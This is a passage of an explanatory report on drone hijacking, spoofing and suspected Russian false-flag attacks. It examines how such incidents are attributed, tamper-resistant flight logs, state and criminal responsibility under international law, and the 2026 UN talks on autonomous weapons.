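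In August Lithuania also warned that Moscow was considering a staged attack. A Baltic intelligence official told Reuters that Russian agencies were planning a possible strike with Ukrainian-made drones on infrastructure in Russia, Poland or the Baltic states, and could carry it out within days of approval. Another official from the region said attacks could take place "between today and never", according to the Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Is Russia Plotting False Flag Op To Test NATO Resolve?* Lithuania sent soldiers to help police guard its gas terminal, a power link with Poland and a large hydroelectric plant.

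Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov dismissed the warnings as "scare stories". The governments that issued them published no primary intelligence, so outsiders had only the officials' word. Western governments had also publicly and correctly warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but that time Washington declassified some of its intelligence. Sikorski hoped the new warnings would deter an attack. If no attack followed, outsiders would be unable to tell whether the warnings had deterred one or none had been planned.

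Some evidence suggests that Russia can reuse captured drones. According to 24 Kanal, Militarnyi published an analysis in August of footage from a Ukrainian interceptor. The footage showed an aircraft resembling Ukraine's long-range FP-1 and FP-2 drones, which might have been a repaired original or a Russian copy. Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, said that Russia was collecting intact Ukrainian drones, repairing them and preparing them for "provocations". He is a well-informed specialist, but he works for Ukraine and gave no proof of the plan.

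A crash in Moldova in June shows how such an attack might confuse investigators. A drone crossed the border during a large Russian attack on Ukraine and exploded near the village of Lopatna. Residents saw Ukrainian writing on the debris. Moldova's foreign ministry said the drone was most likely Ukrainian, while Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, insisted it was Russian, according to Antena 3's *Drona explodată la Orhei este "cel mai probabil, de provenienţă ucraineană"*. One of the published times is presumably wrong, because Antena 3 puts the explosion at 23:20, but Moldova's defence ministry said its surveillance systems recorded the drone crossing the border an hour later, at 00:20, as Point.md reported. Moldova had still not published a final conclusion when 24 Kanal described the case in August.

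By early December 2026, no government had publicly shown that Russia had attacked a NATO country with a captured Ukrainian drone. The closest case to the predicted attack was in Germany, where officials found a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August. The German government blamed Russian operatives the next month, and Russia called the accusation "contrived", according to WYSO's *Poland's prime minister warns of Russian 'accidental' attacks on Ukraine's allies* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that American intelligence agencies believed Putin had personally ordered an escalation that included the failed airport attack, according to Lautman's *Ukrainian Intelligence Warns Russia May Stage False-Flag Attacks Across Europe*. If the German finding is correct, this was a covert Russian attack, but it does not confirm the specific warning because none of these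 accounts describes the drone as a captured Ukrainian one.

Pro-Russian accounts have made the opposite accusation, claiming that Ukraine brought 200 Russian drones to Kyiv for repair so that it could attack European countries and draw NATO into the war. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said there was no evidence for the story and that it might be an alibi Moscow was preparing, according to Fakty ICTV's *ЦПД опроверг фейк о 200 российских дронах в Киеве* (2026). Because both accusations are already circulating, each side has an explanation ready for the next unexplained wreck, regardless of whose drone it is.

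### The missile in the *Oil Platforms* case

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states, considered a disputed missile attack in its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near Kuwait's harbour. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf three days later. When Iran took the case to court, the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked it first.

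American lawyers said Iran had fired a Chinese-designed Silkworm missile from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iranian troops had captured. Iran denied it, and Iraq was another possible culprit. The Americans offered aerial pictures of missile sites, but the judges did not find them clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer gave a statement ten years after the attack, but its English and Arabic versions differed. The United States also cited shipping organisations and publications that had blamed Iran. The court gave these little weight because it could not tell where they had got their information.

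The judges held that the evidence that Iran had fired the missile was insufficient, which was enough to defeat the American claim. They did not decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired it.

The court reached a similar conclusion about a mine that damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in April 1988. Other mines found in the area had serial numbers matching those of mines from an Iranian ship. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines during the war, and a serial number could not show who had laid a particular mine. A Ukrainian serial number on a drone in Poland would not show who sent it either, and it would be even weaker evidence against Ukraine if Russia is known to collect such drones.

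Iran did not win compensation either, because the court found that the American attacks had not breached the treaty provision Iran's claim depended on. The judgment came 16 years after the missile hit the tanker. A government deciding whether to respond to a drone attack has to judge similar evidence within days or hours.

### When a takeover looks like an excuse

Suppose the patrol drone flies into a neutral country and bombs a warehouse, and its army says that an enemy had taken the drone over. The neutral government can learn very little from this statement alone. It may believe a false claim because takeovers and diversions are possible, or doubt a true one because an army that had bombed the warehouse on purpose would say the same thing.

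In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said electronic warfare had sent the drones off course. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. A year later, Tusk warned that Russia planned to send drones or missiles into NATO countries and then call the incidents "accidental". Spoofing has diverted enough drones to make such claims believable, even when they are false.

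An army whose drone was hijacked could try to prove it by giving inspectors the drone's log, its planned route and its control station's records. But these might also reveal the flaw that let the enemy in, which other aircraft may still have. An army that refuses to share them may therefore be hiding a crime or protecting the rest of its fleet.

The enemy may also have reasons to lie. Iran gained prestige at little risk by claiming to have seized American drones in flight, because the drones it displayed had not hurt anyone. If one had hit a ship, claiming to have controlled it would have meant admitting to the attack.

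The many accidents make a staged attack harder to recognise. As an invented example, suppose 40 Ukrainian-made drones come down in NATO countries, 39 by accident and one in an attack staged by Russia. If investigators had a test that correctly flagged 90 per cent of staged attacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of accidents, it would flag an average of 0.9 staged attacks and about two accidents. A flagged drone would therefore have only a 32 per cent chance of being part of a staged attack.

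A government that misjudges an incident may retaliate for an accident and start a wider war, or treat a deliberate attack as an accident and show the attacker that it can strike again. Vargulis says that attributing a drone incident requires careful analysis that can take several days, and he thinks this uncertainty helps Russia. The Baltic intelligence official who spoke to Reuters said the main concern was "political chaos" at NATO headquarters, as members argued over whether and how to respond. A staged attack could cause that argument even if investigators eventually identified who was responsible.

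Waiting even a day before assigning blame can help. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Early news reports blamed Russia. The next day, Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray, although President Zelenskyy at first disputed this. While it waits, a government can take steps that make sense whoever was responsible, such as closing airspace, moving people to shelter, guarding power stations and shooting down any further drones.

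### What better records could add

Tamper-resistant logs would make some of these disputes easier to settle. The drone links its log entries with a hash function, the kind of calculation used in MAVLink signing:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new log entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the result for the previous entry, and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every result after it. Someone who rewrites the log could recalculate them all, so the drone has to send its latest result to an outside record at regular intervals. If it does this once a minute, an enemy who later captures the drone can change only the last minute of entries without being caught.

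A neutral organisation can hold the outside record. A hash result reveals nothing useful about the log, so an army could deposit one every minute without giving away its routes. After an incident, the army could hand over the full log, and the organisation could check that nobody had changed it. To falsely claim a takeover, the army would have to start falsifying the log before the attack, because it could not rewrite the earlier entries afterwards.

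But a secure log can still contain false data. A spoofed drone records the wrong position, and hostile software can write false entries. The log should therefore include samples of the raw satellite signals and readings from the inertial instruments, so that investigators can recalculate the route. If a captor replaces the autopilot, the old log is lost too. A drone cannot send its data while keeping radio silence, and a cheap attack drone is unlikely to carry a recorder that can survive the warhead's explosion. Such logs would be most useful on reusable drones and on diverted ones that land intact.

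A joint investigation of the Baltic incidents could probably do more to establish who directed the drones than any change to the drones themselves. Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and Estonia each saw part of the November flight, and Ukraine should know the route it had planned. Investigators could combine the four countries' observations into one track and compare it with the planned route and with recordings of Russian interference.

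| Explanation | What the planned route would show | What the actual flight would show |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of Russian defences | A route outside the Baltic states | The drone leaves the route where it meets interference. |
| Deliberate redirection | A route outside the Baltic states | The same, perhaps with false signals that change as the drone approaches the border. |
| Navigation or preparation error | A route outside the Baltic states, or one with a mistake in it | The drone drifts without interference, or follows the mistaken route. |
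| Planned use of Baltic airspace | A route through the Baltic states | The drone follows its route. |

This comparison would be a good test of Moscow's claim about opened airspace if Ukraine could show it had not changed the route file afterwards. It would not reliably show whether a diversion was deliberate, because the first two flights might look identical. Russia has the transmitter records that could help most, but little reason to share them.

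The investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, shows that a joint team can trace an attack without the suspect's cooperation. Investigators from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine used missile parts, intercepted phone calls and photographs of the launcher on the road to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Russia rejected the findings and objected to Ukraine's part in the investigation. The verdict came more than eight years after the attack, too late to guide an immediate response. A Baltic team could work faster if its member countries agreed in advance to share radar data, keep their clocks synchronised and let outside experts examine the wreckage.

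## Who is legally responsible for the harm

Even if investigators prove who directed a drone, lawyers still have to decide which state is responsible for its actions. They use the rules of legal attribution, which determine whether conduct counts as an act of a particular state.

Suppose state A owns the patrol drone and state B is the enemy on the north bank. B's soldiers take over the drone in flight and use it to bomb a hospital in state C, a neutral neighbour, killing 12 people. Nobody disputes these facts, so the problems of proof described earlier do not arise.

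### Whose act was it?

Most of the rules come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, which also binds states. Under Article 2, a state is responsible for what people do or fail to do if that conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. A drone is legally a tool, like a rifle, even if its software chooses the target, so lawyers look for the people who used it.

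Under Article 4, whatever a state organ, such as an army, does is an act of the state. The bombing is therefore B's act, even though A bought the drone, launched it and painted its own markings on it. It would still be B's act even if B's soldiers had disobeyed an order to leave C alone. B owes C full reparation, including the cost of rebuilding the hospital and compensation for the victims' families.

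A may have breached a duty of its own by failing to secure the drone, even though it did not bomb the hospital. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It ordered Albania to pay for all the damage.

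C would have a harder case against A than Britain had against Albania. The Commission's articles set out what follows from a breach, but the duty must come from other law, and no treaty specifically requires a state to authenticate the commands its drones accept. C could argue that A must take reasonable care when it flies weapons near neutral territory. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has suggested a related duty. He said states must reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons "for unauthorized use" to protect their populations' right to life, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. But the patients in C's hospital are not part of A's population, and Türk was talking about the spread of weapons.

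Suppose A's engineers had warned six months earlier that the drone accepted unsigned orders. Enabling signing would have taken an afternoon, but A's commanders left it off because they did not want to delay any launches. The bombing is still B's act, but A knew of the danger and did nothing, much as Albania had. C could claim against both states, though it could not recover the same loss twice.

### Could A plead force majeure?

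Under Article 23, a state is excused if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it "materially impossible" to meet an obligation. The Commission's commentary gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into another country. A might argue that B's radio signal, like a storm, was beyond A's control.

The comparison works best if B used a method that no one anticipated, such as a flaw in encryption that experts considered sound. A cannot use the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. According to the commentary, A's contribution has to be substantial, so ignoring the engineers for six months would probably count against it, but a good-faith decision that looks unwise only in hindsight would not.

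A takeover that is unlikely on any one flight can still be foreseeable over a whole campaign. If each flight near C has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in a takeover and A makes 200 flights, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. C could reasonably argue that A accepted that risk.

The cost of better radios would not excuse A either. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* case, between New Zealand and France, held that force majeure does not cover circumstances that only make an obligation more difficult or burdensome. Even if A had a valid excuse, it might still have to compensate others for their losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

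### If B only diverts the drone

Suppose instead that A ordered the drone to bomb an ammunition depot in B, but B's false satellite signals sent it over the hospital. The drone was still carrying out an order from A's soldiers, so the strike is A's act. B is responsible for sending the signals.

In April 1944 American bombers that had lost their way attacked the town of Schaffhausen in neutral Switzerland and killed about 40 people. The United States apologised and paid compensation, and in 1949 it agreed to a final settlement of about 62 million Swiss francs for this and other wartime damage in Switzerland. A state whose drone was diverted by enemy spoofing would have a better excuse than the United States had, because its enemy caused the error. But since the Baltic incidents, an army that attacks a port surrounded by spoofing transmitters can hardly claim that it did not foresee a diversion.

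B's responsibility depends largely on what its soldiers expected to happen. If they calculated a false position that would put the bomb on the hospital, they attacked the hospital with A's weapon. If they were protecting the depot and had no idea where the drone would go, their responsibility is closer to that of a crew that shoots down a drone and cannot control where the wreckage lands.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) offers a test for cases in between. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it is not legally binding. It defines a cyber attack as an operation, offensive or defensive, that is reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Under this definition, using spoofing to push a drone out over open fields would not be an attack, but sending the same signals where the only likely landing place is a town might be.

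### If a private group does it

Under Article 8, hackers who belong to no army still act for a state if they follow its instructions or are under its direction or control. If an intelligence officer from state B tells a group of hackers to crash the drone into the hospital, the attack is B's act.

Suppose B only gives the group money, antennas and a list of A's radio frequencies, and the hackers choose the target. International courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not attribute the rebels' crimes to the United States, because there was no proof that the Americans had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal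 for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007.

Under the stricter test, B is probably not responsible for the bombing. B might be responsible under the looser test, but only if the hackers are organised enough to resemble an armed unit. Volunteers who meet in a chat room probably would not qualify.

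Under Article 11, B can also become responsible after the attack, to the extent that it adopts the conduct as its own, though praise alone is not enough. If B knew that hackers on its territory were preparing the attack and could have stopped them, C could rely on the Corfu Channel case against B.

### What the law of war requires of both armies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires member states to review every new weapon before adopting it. Reviewers must decide whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons anyway. Türkiye has not joined either, and its delegate in Geneva said in September 2026 that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations, as a United Nations transcript records.

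It is unclear how much the legal review of a weapon must cover hacking. Reviewers normally consider the weapon's expected use, and a rifle does not fail review because an enemy might pick it up. But if anyone with a cheap transmitter could take over a drone, the state using it could not reliably direct it at a particular military target, and the law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at one. A drone with a vulnerability that is hard to exploit in practice would probably pass. A later software update might need its own review if it changes how the drone selects targets.

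The review does not replace the precautions that Article 57 requires in each attack. A's commander must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected. If spoofing is common near C, these precautions could mean choosing another route or a drone with better instruments.

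Once B controls the drone, B's operator has these duties too. The operator may be looking through an unfamiliar camera and have only a minute before the drone runs out of fuel. If that is too little time to identify a building, the operator is not allowed to bomb it and can bring the drone down in the river instead.

### Flying the enemy's drone

Armies may lawfully seize and use enemy military equipment. This equipment, called war booty, belongs to the capturing state, which owes the enemy nothing for it. Russia can therefore repair a crashed Ukrainian attack drone and fly it against Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine can do the same with a Russian Shahed drone.

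The rule developed around objects that soldiers could hold, so it is less clear whether B has seized a drone that it controls only by radio. This matters little while the drone is in the air, because B could lawfully have shot it down and A therefore has little ground to complain about interference with its property.

The drone's markings cause more difficulty. Article 39 of Additional Protocol I forbids using the enemy's flags, emblems, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to shield or assist military operations. Some states, including the United States, accept only the ban on using them in combat. In 1947 an American military court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, a German officer whose men had worn American uniforms during the Ardennes offensive. The court gave no reasons, but the prosecution had not proved that the men fought in those uniforms.

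Navies may disguise a warship as an enemy ship, provided it shows its true flag before it attacks. In October 1914 the German cruiser *Emden* entered the harbour of Penang with a false fourth funnel to look British, and raised the German flag just before it opened fire. This exception does not cover drones, so an army that captures one on the ground has to repaint it before using it to attack.

If B hijacks A's drone in flight, it cannot remove A's markings. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a disagreement among its experts about a similar case, in which an army takes control of an enemy missile site through a computer network. Most thought the army may not use the site to attack while it carries enemy markings. A minority thought the answer should depend on whether the army could remove or cover them. The majority's rule is easier to apply, and it prevents an army from seeking out weapons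 it cannot repaint so that it can attack under enemy markings. However, the rule would also prevent B from using A's drone to attack A's guns, though B could still crash it into a field.

The ban also covers the attack on C's hospital, because the markings belong to B's enemy. Russia would break the same rule if it attacked Poland with a drone that still carried Ukrainian markings, whether or not it could lawfully attack Poland.

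### Passwords, paint and protected signals

Most experts do not treat a false IFF reply like a false uniform, because they read "emblems" and "insignia" in Article 39 as things people can see. Britain's military manual lists the use of enemy passwords and signals among lawful ruses, and the *Tallinn Manual* relies on that list. One argument for treating a false reply like a false uniform is that a radar crew cannot see the paint on a distant drone and relies on its IFF reply.

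Perfidy, a different kind of deception, means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. An enemy that passes its drone off as one of A's does not commit perfidy, because the law does not require A's gunners to spare their own aircraft, which they do for practical reasons.

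| What B's drone does | An older equivalent | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A's IFF challenge with a stolen key | Giving a sentry the right password | Generally yes, as a ruse |
| Attacks while carrying A's painted markings | Fighting in enemy uniform | No |
| Sends a medical aircraft's radar code, then kills A's soldiers | Hiding a gun team under a red cross | No, it is perfidy |
| Sends a civil airliner's code, then kills A's soldiers | Attacking while dressed as a civilian | No, it is perfidy |

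A signal can have the same legal role as a painted sign. For example, an annex to Additional Protocol I lets medical aircraft identify themselves by radio and radar code as well as by the red cross.

The experts also disagreed about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. In the *Tallinn Manual*'s example, an attacker kills an enemy commander by sending false instructions to the commander's pacemaker, which accepts them as coming from a doctor. Most of the experts considered this perfidy because the attacker betrayed the device's confidence. The others thought only a person can have confidence in something. The same disagreement would arise if A's automatic guns spared any aircraft that sent a medical code and B sent that code to get a bomb past them. Misusing the code would be unlawful on either view.

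Oddly, when B turns a hijacked drone on A's guns, painted markings that nobody notices can therefore make the attack unlawful, even though the IFF reply that deceives the gunners may be lawful. The *Tallinn Manual* reduces the problem by applying the ban only when the enemy can see the markings. Treating an IFF reply as a uniform would protect gunners better, but it would also forbid a form of deception that air forces have used since the Second World War.

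### Who could go to prison?

A state can owe compensation even if nobody has committed a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies only to human beings and usually requires intent. For example, it is a war crime to intentionally attack a hospital that is not a military target. Under Article 30, a prosecutor must show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

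B's operator is guilty if the operator recognised the hospital and steered the drone into it. An operator who honestly mistook it for a barracks is not guilty of this crime. The commander in A who ignored the engineers' warning is not guilty of it either, because the commander was careless about a radio link but did not intend to bomb patients. If C is a member of the court, the court's prosecutors can pursue B's operator even if B is not a member, although B might refuse to hand the operator over.

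Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. A commander is liable if forces under their effective control commit a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. B's commander could be convicted for doing nothing while the unit's operators prepared to attack the hospital.

Article 28 is much harder to apply to an autonomous drone. The drone is not a subordinate, because it cannot intend anything and so cannot commit the crime that the commander should have prevented. A court martial also cannot deter it. A commander who launches a drone knowing that it will hit a hospital is guilty as the person who used the weapon. A commander who did not know but should have could be convicted under Article 28 if soldiers had intentionally attacked the hospital, but not under Article 30 if only the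 drone's software chose it. Replacing soldiers with software can therefore raise the standard for convicting the commander.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons say that this leaves some killings for which nobody can fairly be punished, because the programmer did not know about the attack, the commander could not predict what the software would choose, and no operator had a link to stop it. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, applies the argument to the drones at Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia. He argues that international law regulates human decisions and does not fit machines that select targets without them. Many proposals focus on keeping a human in control, but he wants rules for cases in which that control is absent, according to Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026).

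The argument becomes stronger if the weapon keeps learning after launch. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that testers certify such a weapon before it encounters the conditions that will change it, and that an enemy can feed it misleading data. A commander could then rely on a valid certificate for a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in the tests. The drones from Ukraine are not known to learn this way.

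The usual answer is that the people who decided to build, approve and launch the weapon remain responsible. "The commander remains accountable," Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in APR's *Killer robots* (2026), adding that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. A commander who launches a drone without knowing how it chooses targets may be acting unlawfully by launching it. Armies can punish negligence under their own rules, and the state owes compensation even if nobody goes to prison.

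The reply is convincing about states and about commanders who ignored warnings, but less so about criminal punishment for an attack that nobody foresaw. That problem predates autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Autonomy could make such cases more common, and it removes the crew whose decisions investigators could examine.

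A hostile takeover narrows the responsibility gap in one way, because a person on the other side intended to redirect the drone. That person may be hard to identify and impossible to arrest. A takeover also makes it easier to shift blame. The drone's owner can blame the hackers, the manufacturer can blame the owner for leaving cryptographic signing turned off, and the attacking side can say that the drone malfunctioned. Clear records of who approved each weapon and who knew about its flaws would help assign responsibility more than a new theory of machine guilt would.

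In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz agrees that responsibility in war remains human, but thinks this debate can distract from a larger problem. Schwarz proposes asking whether current practice is leading to a more violent future, instead of asking how to make the weapons comply with the law.

### Can victims sue the manufacturer?

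The International Criminal Court can try a company's employees but not the company itself. An engineer who planted a backdoor so that an attacker could bomb hospitals might be guilty of helping to commit the crime, but one who only wrote careless code would not be.

Families from C might instead sue the manufacturer in a national court for selling a defective product. In the United States they would face strong defences. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are protected from such suits if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. A manufacturer that hid a flaw in its control link could lose this protection.

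Victims who sue would also have to deal with the law's special treatment of combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis weapon system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. Its new product liability directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026, and a hacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if the hacker exploited a defect. But the directive mainly concerns consumers, and nobody has tested it in a case about a weapon an army was using in war.

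### What states have agreed

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" and the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The principles are not binding, and a state that follows this one only has to consider the risks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, the principles remained a starting point for a group of government experts that met in Geneva until September 2026.

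The group's later drafts cover takeover less. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, does not mention hacking, spoofing or captured weapons. It confirms that people and states have duties under the law of war and cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. It also calls for states to be able to deactivate a weapon in time, which would help after a takeover if the command still worked.

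Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. It is aimed at software that learns during a mission. It would do little against a hijacker, because a hijacker who alters the mission is also a human intervening, and the clause does not require that person to be authorised.

The December draft also included a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States could keep a few, but only for training and developing countermeasures. The paragraph might have stopped a captor from using such a weapon in combat. But on 3 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed it from a later draft. Some delegations objected to the word "shall", and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group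 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia said the text should have addressed the risk of weapons reaching unauthorised users through arms transfers.

The ICRC came closest to raising this kind of misuse when it warned, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that states and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people. It proposed banning those weapons and limiting others to attacking objects that are always military, such as tanks and radars. This would reduce mistakes, but an enemy who could rewrite the target list could also remove that limit.

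The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called it "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. In den Bosch's summary of the report a week later listed human control, measures to reduce risks, and accountability, but did not mention hacking or capture. This is only weak evidence about the report's wording, because a summary can leave things out. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that, at the same meeting, Russia said existing law fully applies to these weapons and it saw no convincing case for more restrictions.

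The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on firm rules. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, delegates announced a compromise that gives experts two years to draw up an instrument. The Science Diplomat's headline, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), is a fair summary of the result.

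The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the experts had no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that the experts must also consider whether existing law needs to be developed. They could therefore require protection against takeover, or settle whether an army may attack with a hijacked drone that still carries its original owner's markings.
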